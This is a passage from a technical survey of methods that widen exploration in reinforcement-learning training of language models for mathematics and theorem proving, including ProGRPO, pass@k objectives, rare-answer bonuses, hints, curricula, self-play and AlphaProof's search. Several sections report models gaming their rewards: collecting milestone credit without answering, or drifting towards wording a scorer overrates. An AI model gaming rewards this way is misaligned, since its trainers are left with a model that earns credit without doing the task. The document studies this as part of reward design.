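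OPEFO averaged 52.4%, 2.3 points above GRPO with one update per batch, and needed almost no extra computation. Its pass@32 on the 2024 AIME was 62.4%, a lead of about a third of one problem. Xu and colleagues report that λ averaged about 0.001 over the run, so OPEFO typically changed an update by a tenth of a percent. A correction that small probably didn't produce the whole gain. Xu and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on the test sets, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

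Yang and colleagues' method, position-aware entropy calibration or PAEC, looks for the points where the model is undecided between plausible continuations. At each position, it keeps only the most likely tokens, so nonsense tokens can't earn a bonus. It then calculates

score = H′ / log m + 0.3 × 2p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

where m is the number of tokens it kept, H′ is their entropy, and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. Two candidates at 50% each score 1.3, and two candidates at 90% and 10% score 0.53. PAEC gives most of the entropy bonus to roughly the top fifth of positions in each answer. In one example these included words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let", which often begin a new step. If the average entropy at the chosen positions falls below a fixed fraction of its starting level, a second term penalises the shortfall.

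On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PAEC raised average single-attempt accuracy from GRPO's 30.3% to 32.7%. When Yang and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts, accuracy rose more, from 35.5% to 41.6%. Nearly all of that gain came from solving nine more of the 90 AIME problems. Removing either the choice of positions or the penalty eliminated about half of the gain, and spreading the bonus over more positions eliminated most of it. A majority vote depends on agreement between attempts, so it tests exploration only indirectly.

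### Treating successes and failures differently

Other methods change how much the model learns from each attempt. *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhu and others (2025), who found that penalising only wrong answers can make a model's solutions more varied.

The earlier example with solutions A and B shows why this might happen. Rewarding successes with +1 and penalising failures with −1 produce the same average update, but the updates reach B in different ways. With a learning rate of 1, B's logit changes as follows:

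| Attempt | Change in B's logit if training only rewards successes | Change in B's logit if training only penalises failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes B (1%) | +0.99 | 0 |
| Model writes A (10%) | −0.01 | 0 |
| Model fails (89%) | 0 | +0.01 |

When training only rewards successes, B gains only on the rare occasions when the model samples it, and loses a little each time A appears. If training only penalises failures instead, B gains from every failure, even if the model never writes it. The updates also stop once the model stops failing, so random sampling no longer shifts probability from one solution to the other. A still gains ten times as much as B from each failure, so the method slows the narrowing without reversing it. A failed attempt may also contain sound steps, and the penalty makes those less likely too.

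Li and colleagues keep the rewards for success but make them smaller for answers the model already writes confidently. Their method, ProGRPO, changes GRPO's score to

new score = score + α · ( c(problem) − c(answer) )

where c is a typical token probability, calculated from the fifth of the tokens that the model found least predictable. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, so that each success scores +1, and that α is 1 and c(problem) is 0.3. A familiar solution with a confidence of 0.6 then scores 0.7, and an unusual one with a confidence of 0.2 scores 1.1. When all eight attempts fail, ProGRPO leaves the scores at zero.

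The results are the strongest of any method in this section at 32 attempts. These are averages over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Measure | Base model | GRPO | ProGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 23.6% | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@32 | 57.1% | 54.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@1 | 23.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | pass@32 | 62.9% | 63.1% | 72.2% |

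On average, the extra variety did not reduce single-attempt accuracy, although both models did slightly worse than GRPO on Minerva. The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained only one point over its base at pass@32, and on one set of programming problems ProGRPO's pass@16 was 54.1%, compared with 53.8% for GRPO.

### Rewarding the best of k attempts

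If the aim is to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, training can reward that directly. Walder and Karkhanis give an attempt credit only for what it adds to a set of k. For n attempts with c successes, each success scores

C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

and each failure scores zero. The top of the fraction counts the sets in which all the other attempts fail. With eight attempts and k = 4, a lone success scores 0.5. If four attempts succeed, each scores only 0.057, and if six succeed, each scores zero, because every set of four already contains another success. With k = 1, every success scores 0.125 regardless of the others.

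The method therefore shifts training from easy problems to hard ones. *RSPO* (2025), which studies the same objective, describes further practice on a problem as redundant once the model is almost sure to solve it within k attempts.

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with different values of k and averaged three runs of each:

| Model and task | Measure | k = 1 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | pass@1 | 22.2% | 20.7% |
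| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | pass@16 | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | pass@1 | 51.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | pass@16 | 56.8% | 61.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) was one to three points lower than usual. Training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1 prevented this drop and still improved pass@k for every larger k tested.

The largest effect came on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. With k = 1, Gemma solved only 12% of the training puzzles even once during training. With k = 8, it solved 84%, and its pass@1 on new puzzles rose from 2% to 27%. Ordinary training, with k = 1, had stalled because most of the puzzles were hard for the model. Unlike GRPO, however, it did not divide the scores by their standard deviation. That division also strengthens updates on hard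 problems, so GRPO might have stalled less.

There is a good argument for using pass@k to diagnose a model but not to train it. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the pass@k gradient for a single problem always has the same direction as the pass@1 gradient and differs only in length, by the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) from the overtraining argument. In the example with A and B, training on the exact pass@k gradient would take the model through the same series of policies as ordinary training. When the model's success rate reached 90%, A would still be 77 times as likely as B. With k = 4, the gradient would then be only 0.4% of its ordinary size. The objective gives no credit for a second method, so B would survive longer only because training had nearly stopped. If all the attempts fail, every score is zero, as in GRPO.

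Training on several problems at once can also make pass@k and pass@1 conflict. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, and an update changes these rates to 85% and 6%. Average pass@1 falls by 2 points, but average pass@8 rises by 2.7 points, because the model still almost never fails the easy problem eight times in a row.

The objective also makes training noisier, especially when k is close to the number of attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes scores that average to zero to make updates more stable. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhipeng Chen and others on how pass@k training affects entropy and the variety of answers.

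### Bonuses for rare answers

None of these methods records what the model has already tried. The upper confidence bound rule did this for the two buttons, adding a larger bonus for the one tried less often. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the rule's usual form in reinforcement learning, which adds β/√n to the reward, where n is the number of earlier visits. But a language model almost never produces the same complete text twice, so there are few repeat visits to count.

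Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, get round this by counting only final answers. Even after many attempts, their base models had given fewer than 50 different answers to a typical mathematics problem. The bonus for answer a to problem x is

b(x, a) = min( 1, 1/√N(x, a) )

where N(x, a) is the number of times the model has given that answer during training.

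Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail. Seven give the answer 118, which the model has given 400 times, and one gives 42, which it has given four times. Ordinary GRPO scores all eight at zero, so the two answers tie. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the model has given an answer, adds 1/√400 = 0.05 for the common answer and 1/√4 = 0.5 for the rare one. If training subtracts the average bonus of the other seven attempts, the rare answer scores +0.45 and each common one scores −0.06. The rare answer's lead shrinks as the model repeats it. Its bonus falls to 0.1 after 100 uses, and after 400 the two answers tie again.

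The original rule is less justified here than with the buttons, because pressing a button again gives more information about its chance of paying out, while a wrong answer is wrong every time. Song and colleagues found that the plain bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their results on new ones. They suspect that it led the models to keep repeating wrong answers.

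Subtracting a constant worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three uses, zero on the fourth and negative after that. When every attempt in a group is correct, the method drops the bonus, since it would penalise the model for repeating the right answer. In most comparisons on Llama and Qwen models, this version had the best pass@k at every k from 1 to 32. The gains in single-attempt accuracy could come late, and on the Qwen model this version was behind GRPO at step 100.

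Song and colleagues distinguish variety over the course of training from variety within one batch. A model could earn the bonus by writing eight copies of its least-used answer. They therefore tested a second method, which penalises each attempt according to how many others in its group give the same answer. In the group above, the seven copies of 118 would each score −0.75 and the single 42 would score zero. On questions the model hadn't yet solved, groups of eight contained 5.4 different answers on average with this method, 4.9 with the bonus for rare answers and 4.8 with GRPO. The model trained with the penalty explored less over the whole of training, but at the end it did better when given many attempts.

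### New answers and new methods

Counting final answers takes little compute, but it can reward the wrong kind of novelty. The AIME problem from the earlier experiment asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the answer is 117. Factoring the equation and writing a program that checks all 40,401 pairs both give 117, so a bonus for rare answers would not distinguish between the two methods. Someone who factors the equation correctly but counts the pair (0, 0) twice gets 118, and that answer would earn a bonus even though it comes from the same method with a counting mistake.

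For proofs, the count gives the learner almost no information, because all accepted proofs of a theorem share one outcome and all rejected proofs share another. Song and colleagues limit their method to problems with a manageable number of checkable answers.

They also show that counting answers helps only if the model can generalise. For example, a million different solutions might lead to only ten answers. If learning about one solution reveals nothing about the others, the number a learner may have to try is proportional to the million solutions. If seeing one solution reveals which others share its answer, that number depends on the ten answers instead.

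A bonus for novel internal representations aims closer to the method. It describes each attempt by a list of numbers φ taken from the model's own activations, and compares it with earlier attempts. A standard form from the theory of bandits is

b = √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier attempts. Suppose 99 attempts had the same φ, a vector of length 1. Another attempt with that φ gets a bonus of 0.1, and one with a φ at right angles to it gets a bonus of 1. One halfway between them gets 0.71. The bonus therefore behaves like 1/√n, but attempts that resemble one another share a count.

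Tuyls and others applied this idea in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, mentioned earlier. Such a bonus could in principle distinguish factoring from checking every pair, even though both give 117. But representations can also differ because of wording, length or language, so the bonus helps the model find new methods only to the extent that its representations reflect method more than style.

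### Evolution strategies

The methods so far vary the text that one model writes. Evolution strategies instead vary the model. Training makes N copies of the model, adds a different random change εᵢ to the parameters of each copy, and scores the answers they write. It then updates the original parameters θ by

θ ← θ + (α / N) Σ zᵢ εᵢ

where zᵢ is a copy's reward after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The update moves the model towards the random changes that worked and away from those that didn't. It needs no gradients, which saves memory.

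Copies of a model find more solutions together when they differ in what they can solve. Suppose one of eight copies solves a problem half the time and the other seven never do. One attempt from each gives a 50% chance of success. Eight attempts from a single model with the same average success rate, 6.25%, give a 40% chance.

In August 2026, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared this method with GRPO using matched amounts of computation. Three models trained on grade-school mathematics, and the fourth, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained on competition problems. Each cell gives average pass@1 and then pass@32:

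| Model | Base model | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0%, 80.2% | 42.9%, 79.9% | 41.5%, 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1%, 78.6% | 47.1%, 77.0% | 45.9%, 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1%, 83.0% | 61.0%, 81.5% | 59.6%, 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7%, 77.4% | 52.9%, 78.0% | 49.9%, 78.9% |

Evolution strategies had the highest pass@32 every time, but never led the base model by more than two points. The method improved single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) less than GRPO did, and slightly lowered it for the 7-billion-parameter model. Part of its pass@32 advantage may therefore come from changing the model's behaviour less. Yue and colleagues found that GRPO, too, lost little coverage early in training. Comparing the two methods at the same pass@1, rather than after the same amount of computation, would help show how much of the advantage comes from this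 smaller change.

Ba and colleagues also used evolution strategies for the first half of training and GRPO for the second. On the distilled model, this kept nearly all of GRPO's single-attempt gain and raised pass@32 to 79.2%. On the other three models, it left pass@32 below the base model's.

The parameters moved about 40 times as far from their starting values as they did under GRPO. Most of that movement seems to have had little effect, because undoing the many small changes left performance on the training task roughly the same. Average scores on other tasks mostly held up too, but Ba and colleagues warn that the losses on particular tasks could matter for a model that has to keep learning new ones.

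### Whether the remedies add new solutions

ProGRPO and evolution strategies have the best evidence for preserving variety, because their trained models' average pass@32 stayed above the base model's. For the entropy controls, pass@k training and the bonuses for rare answers, the evidence mostly shows that they do better than ordinary training. That is an easier comparison, since Song and colleagues found that a model in ordinary training eventually solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did with the same number of attempts. Gemma's jump from 12% to 84% on the grid puzzles shows that the objective can greatly change what a model finds during training, but not how many of those puzzles the original model would have solved with as many attempts.

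The evidence that these methods produce new solutions is weaker. These studies tested their models with at most 64 attempts per problem. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 52% chance of missing it in 32 attempts, so raising that rate to 20% would improve pass@32 without adding any solution the base model lacked. ProGRPO's gain of 11 points on the 7-billion-parameter model could come largely from such increases. Chen and colleagues allowed more attempts in their experiment that updated only on failed problems, but that gain too may have come from a wider search rather than a new method.

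A better training signal also has a limited effect on very rare solutions. A bonus for a rare answer has no effect until the model writes that answer. Penalising failures can raise the probability of solutions the model has never written, but it also raises the probability of wrong answers it has never written. Suppose known failures take up 99% of a model's probability, and training removes them all and scales up the remaining answers in proportion. Each remaining answer becomes 100 times as likely, so a solution that the model would have written once in a billion attempts now appears once in ten million.

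## Bringing the reward within reach with hints, easier problems and partial credit

The methods in the previous section change how a model learns from its attempts, which helps little when every attempt fails. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods in *POPE*, using problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. An entropy bonus and a looser clipping limit made about as few of the problems solvable as plain GRPO, and a pass@k objective did worse. Another approach is to change the task so that some attempts succeed, for example by giving the model the first half of a solution.

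### Starting a proof partway through

Suppose a proof takes 12 steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. The trainer can write the first few steps into the prompt and ask the model to finish:

| Steps given | Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in 1.9 million | 0.0004% |
| 6 | one in 1,372 | 0.6% |
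| 10 | 9% | 53% |

Giving the model half the proof makes success almost 1,400 times as likely, but 99.4% of groups still contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. Giving it ten steps raises the share of groups with a success to more than half.

The trainer can then work backwards. Suppose practice raises the success rate on each of the last two steps to 90%. With nine steps given, the model now finishes the proof in 0.3 × 0.9², or 24%, of attempts. Once the model has learned the third-last step too, the trainer gives only eight. By the time the model starts from nothing, it has learned the other 11 steps and succeeds in 0.3 × 0.9¹¹, or 9%, of attempts, so its success rate never drops below 9%. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution under ordinary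 training, but only polynomially when the model learns in this reverse order.

Several methods automatically choose how much of a solution to give the model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the first part of a reference solution only after every unaided attempt has failed, and keeps a guided attempt only if it earns a higher reward than all the unaided ones. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the given part to hold the success rate near a target, then shortens it to zero by the end of training. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) argues for a target of about 50%, where a group of attempts is most likely to contain both successes and failures. Steering groups towards that rate made training on software tasks 1.6 to 2 times as fast.

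Working backwards is less useful when one step needs an idea the model almost never produces. The model can finish the proof when the trainer supplies that step, but almost always fails without it. Practice on the later steps doesn't teach the missing idea, because the training updates only cover text the model wrote itself.

### How a hint can teach what it contains

Qu and colleagues found a partial way around this. They took 256 hard problems with human-written solutions and looked for the shortest opening of each solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints. The table gives results on the 256 training problems and on HMMT 2025, a competition generally considered harder than the AIME:

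| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| GRPO on the hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| GRPO with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Imitating the full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| GRPO with hints and the easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

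The model took all these tests without hints, so it had learned something it could use on its own. Qu and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models' habit of restating and rechecking earlier steps. While finishing a guided solution, the model restates parts of the hint in its own words, and a success reinforces those words too. To test this explanation, the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them.

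The hard problems were easier than the selection rule suggests. GRPO without hints raised pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%, so the model must have solved some of them by itself. A problem with a success rate of 0.57%, the average here, has a 48% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts. The hints therefore mostly helped on problems the model could already solve on rare occasions, and the experiment provides less evidence about problems whose success rate is truly near zero.

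### Hints from the model's own successes

The hints can also come from the model itself. Setlur and colleagues took 1,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, and kept sampling from the same model until it had solved each one once. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trained the model both to complete these partial solutions and to solve the problems without them.

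This model's accuracy on the training problems without hints was over 45 percentage points higher than that of a model trained to imitate the same solutions before reinforcement learning. Both used the same total computation, including the initial sampling. This model also improved on new problems, with pass@1 on the 2025 AIME rising from 38.2% to 61.3%. Even training only on problems with hints improved results without them, though this took much longer when the hints covered nearly the whole solution.

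On one problem, the model moved away from the method its hints suggested. More than half the hints mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used that theorem in about 90% of its answers. During training it gradually switched to a theorem of Dirichlet that had appeared in under 2% of its answers.

This makes better use of a success but does not make the first one come sooner. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it still needs about a million attempts to get a hint. The benefit comes afterwards, because with ordinary training the model would learn from that success once and then go back to failing.

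### Adding someone else's solution to the group

A more direct remedy is to add a correct solution from a stronger model to the model's own attempts. If seven attempts fail and the added solution counts as the eighth, the model gets a full update from a group that would otherwise have produced none.

Learning from this text is difficult because the model would almost never have written it. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the update by the text's probability under the model divided by its probability under the source. Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If the model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% lower than the source does, the weight is about 0.00004, whereas 1% higher makes it about 21,000. Limiting the weights makes training more stable but biases the updates.

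Setlur and colleagues' method did better on new problems than both importance weighting and LUFFY, which mixes outside solutions into the group. They also found that importance weighting made the updates noisier. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on human-written solutions.

Imitating the outside solutions before reinforcement learning avoids the weights but causes other problems. In the table above, imitating full human solutions left the model worse on HMMT than no training did, probably because people write proofs in a very different style from the model's reasoning. In Setlur and colleagues' experiment, the model imitated solutions it had written itself, and token entropy fell as low as 0.01 during the reinforcement learning that followed. Hints avoid both problems because the model writes everything it learns from.

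### Ordering problems by difficulty

A curriculum starts with problems the model can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. For a success rate p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

The chance that a problem provides a training signal is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. If practice on easier problems raises p on a hard problem from 0.001 to 0.05, the hard problem becomes about 40 times as likely to provide a signal.

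Whether easier problems help depends on what they have in common with the hard ones. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%, an example of the interference between problems described earlier. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly and an unrelated one slowed it greatly. The earlier experiments with string functions and an invented language were favourable cases because their short problems used the same steps as their long ones.

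Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with a small number of solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they first gave the model 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 training problems and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then trained the model to imitate 20 to 43 teacher solutions to problems near its limit, which had either taken it more than 32 attempts or gone unsolved. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on problems hard enough to stretch it but easy enough to yield some rewards.

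They tested five models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a set of 500 competition problems. These are the averages of the three pass@256 scores:

| Model | Base model | GRPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

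The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved between them, and failed on only 38 that the base models had solved. Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern after long training on a fixed set of problems.

The exact figures are doubtful. The pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply that the base model left 53 problems unsolved, but the published count is 86. For Qwen2.5-7B, one table gives a pass@1 of 63.9% on the 500 competition problems after the curriculum, and another gives 46.1%. The DeepSeek model started at only 15.2% on the same problems, although a much smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 47.7% in the evolution-strategies study. Many of the DeepSeek model's answers may have been cut off or marked wrong for their format, so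 some of its gain may come from finishing answers and formatting them correctly. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions and the curriculum separately, so their results can't show which of the two mattered.

### Rewarding the steps

Instead of making the problem easier, a trainer can pay for progress on it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe a kind of dense reward that scores each step of reasoning, known as a step-level or process reward. With process rewards, the model maximises

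E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K ]

where R_k is the score for step k and K is the number of steps.

A model can earn such rewards without solving the problem. Suppose a checker gives 0.1 for every valid step and 1 for a complete proof. A complete 12-step proof earns 2.2, but 30 valid steps that do not lead to a proof earn 3. In the dense-reward experiment described earlier, one model learned to collect nearly all the credit for intermediate milestones and never gave the correct answer.

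A safer rule pays for the change in the estimated chance of success,

R_k = V_k − V_(k−1)

where V_k is the estimate after step k. The sum is V_K − V₀, however many steps the model writes, so a pointless step earns nothing and going back and forth earns nothing overall. The rule is only as good as the estimates. One way to obtain them is to let the model finish the proof many times from each step and count the successes. In the 12-step example, this works after ten correct steps, when 9% of completions succeed. After two correct steps, one success takes about 170,000 completions, so a good opening looks as worthless as a bad one.

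A trained scoring model can make estimates without these completions by generalising from other problems. But Pan and colleagues point out that the policy's text becomes less like the scorer's training data as training changes the policy, and that small changes in wording can change a score considerably. Training then reinforces whatever wording the scorer overrates.

### Inventing theorems to practise on

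Self-play gives a chess program an opponent of the right strength. Some theorem provers imitate this with two roles, a conjecturer that writes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained the conjecturer on statements that the current prover could barely prove, so the exercises became harder as the prover improved. A proof checker judged every proof, so nobody had to supply solutions. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection. The best earlier result, from repeatedly training a model on its own successful proofs, was 13.1%.

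A conjecturer rewarded only for difficulty can produce statements that are hard but useless. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tended to narrow to a few topics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a worse problem in longer runs. More than 80% of the conjectures eventually consisted of several claims joined by "or", while fewer than 10% of the theorems they wanted to prove had that form.

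Their remedy has two parts. The conjecturer sees an unsolved target theorem and must write an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, then rates how relevant and how clean the new statement is. The conjecturer's reward is

(1 − s) × g

where s is the share of the prover's eight attempts that succeed and g is the guide's rating, from 0 to 1. A conjecture that the prover solves twice in eight attempts, with a rating of 0.8, earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Conjectures that the prover never solves, or that are among the easiest 30% in the batch, earn nothing.

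Bailey and colleagues ran this on 3,323 target theorems with a 7-billion-parameter prover. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of those, but it used 8 million attempts, including those at its own conjectures. When the conjecturer didn't see the targets and had no guide, it produced many difficult problems, but the system did no better than plain reinforcement learning. The guide mattered less than seeing the targets. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the guide and 65.5% without it.

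Self-play also depends on the prover keeping some variety. When a training method made the prover's entropy collapse, it succeeded on either every attempt or none for almost every conjecture. The conjecturer then earned no rewards and stopped improving.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out when such a system keeps proving new theorems. They model theorems as a network, linking two if any prover of the kind they study would have nearly the same chance of proving either. The conjecturer moves from theorems the prover can already prove to linked ones. If, for every finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share of the links lead outside the set, the number of theorems the system can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The new theorems may still be worthless, such as ever longer sums, so Chen and Li also propose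 a conjecturer that favours theorems leading to many different parts of the network.

### Learning from what a failed proof did prove

A failed attempt to prove one theorem may still prove another. Suppose a model tries to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd n. It writes the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), notes that one of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, and gets no further. This proves only that n³ − n is divisible by 6. Hindsight relabelling makes divisibility by 6 the goal and trains on the attempt as a success. Every valid partial proof then provides some training signal, even if the model never proves the original theorem.

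The technique can't guarantee that these by-products help with the original theorem. In *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers construct problems on which the technique doesn't help at all. They join K small logic puzzles, each with K true-or-false variables, into one puzzle that is solved only if every part is. The learner must set the first variable of every part before any of the others. Only one value of each first variable works, and the learner has no initial reason to prefer either.

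With K = 20, the joined puzzle has 400 variables. Solving the parts separately takes at most two tries for the first variable of each part, or 40 in all. A learner that only estimates whether the whole puzzle can still be solved needs at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, attempts on average. This holds even if it always finds out whether the puzzle can still be solved as soon as it has set the 20 first variables, because a "no" doesn't show which of them is wrong. Hindsight relabelling does not reduce this number. It can use a failed attempt to teach the learner to produce that particular list of values, but the learner can already produce any list.

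Another example from Pinon and colleagues concerns provers that split a theorem into subgoals. The prover must choose n hidden bits before it can split the goal into n separate checks, one for each bit. A single attempt would be enough to show which bits are wrong. But the algorithm they study records only whether the whole set of subgoals is provable, so it needs at least 2^(n−1) steps on average, or about 2 billion for 32 bits.

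Pinon and colleagues believe the weakness extends to AlphaZero and PPO, but their proofs cover only simplified algorithms, and they acknowledge that other versions might behave differently. Standard logic-puzzle solvers work out which choices caused a failure and solve the joined puzzle easily. A language model that read the list of failed checks before trying again could do the same with the hidden bits.

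### Who has to know the solution

The main objection to hints and teachers is that they require a known solution, which an open problem doesn't have. Better hints don't remove this difficulty. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to write the hints, but that model works from the reference solution.

A model needs solutions only to the problems it trains on, which weakens the objection. Mathematicians have published an enormous number of proofs, and Qu and colleagues' hints improved results on competition problems that the model had not trained on. These methods may therefore prepare a model for an open problem that can be solved by combining known ideas in a new way. They help much less if the problem needs an idea that no existing proof contains.

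The other methods avoid the objection, at least in principle. Hints taken from a model's own successful attempts need no outside solution, but the model must first solve the same problem once. A curriculum of existing problems needs only a way to check the answers. A process reward based on whether each step is valid also works without a known solution, unlike one based on milestones that somebody has worked out in advance. Hindsight relabelling and invented conjectures depend least on existing knowledge, because a proof checker can confirm results that nobody has stated before.

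Bailey and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that this can work, since their system proved theorems that plain reinforcement learning had missed, without being given any of their proofs. However, most of the targets came from school to undergraduate exercises, which usually have similar but easier versions. In Chen and Li's account, the system reaches a theorem only if a chain of small steps leads to it from theorems the prover can already prove. For an open problem, nobody can be sure in advance that such a chain exists, or that a conjecturer would find it among the other possible directions.

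## Searching while solving a problem

A model that explores poorly on its own can still guide a good search. In AlphaZero, the network suggested moves and evaluated positions, and a separate procedure decided which lines of play to examine. Some researchers use the same design for open problems. Training then only has to produce a model that guides the search well, because the exploration happens while the system works on the problem.

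This suits open problems because one success can make a search worthwhile, even after 25,000 failures, as long as a checker recognises it.

### Many attempts and a checker

The simplest way to search is to make many independent attempts and keep the best one. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) calls this best-of-N. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes about 4.6/p attempts.

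Narrowing a model can make this search much faster or much slower, depending on the problem. In the earlier example, the model first wrote solution A 10% of the time and solution B 1% of the time. Training then raised A to 98.6% and cut B to 0.4%. Suppose a new problem needs one of the same two methods, and the model chooses each method at the same rates as in the example. If A's method works, training cuts the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of solving the problem from 44 to 2. If only B's method works, training raises that number from about 460 to about 1,150. In the version of the example where B fell to 0.01%, it rises to about 46,000. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as Yang's trained models did on some problems, more attempts don't help.

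The checker also has to be very reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. Ten thousand attempts then produce about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that the checker accepts. A proof checker avoids such errors, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, used repeated sampling on 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that another model, Gemini, guessed 500 answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. It eliminated 99% of the wrong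 answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof builds a proof from tactics, which are short commands that each carry out one step, such as simplifying an expression. After each tactic, Lean returns the current assumptions and the remaining goals. A network with 3 billion parameters takes these as input, suggests further tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search chooses between tactics with a formula much like AlphaZero's.

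Like DeepSeek's tree search, AlphaProof can consider only the steps it samples. But it samples more tactics at the places it visits often, taking another batch whenever

n ≤ C · N^α

where n is the number of batches it has already sampled at this point, N is the number of visits, and C and α are constants.

Suppose the network gives the necessary tactic a probability of 1%, and each batch contains six tactics. The first batch has a 6% chance of including it. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, the search samples about 50 batches over 2,500 visits, which raises the chance to 95%. The search still depends on the network, because a tactic with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in those 300 samples.

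AlphaProof also searches separately for proofs of independent subgoals. If a tactic splits a theorem into two parts, and each part takes 1,000 attempts on average to prove, proving both in the same attempt would take about a million. Proving them separately takes about 2,000, because the search can keep the first proof while it looks for the second.

AlphaProof's search prioritizes the subgoal that looks hardest, because all the difficulty may lie there, as in the earlier example of ten lemmas. It therefore values a set of subgoals by the longest proof that any of them still needs, rather than by the combined length of the proofs.

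AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any earlier point, because it has no opponent's reply to wait for. It also merges tactics that lead to the same position, so it doesn't search the same continuation twice.

### Practising on variants of one theorem

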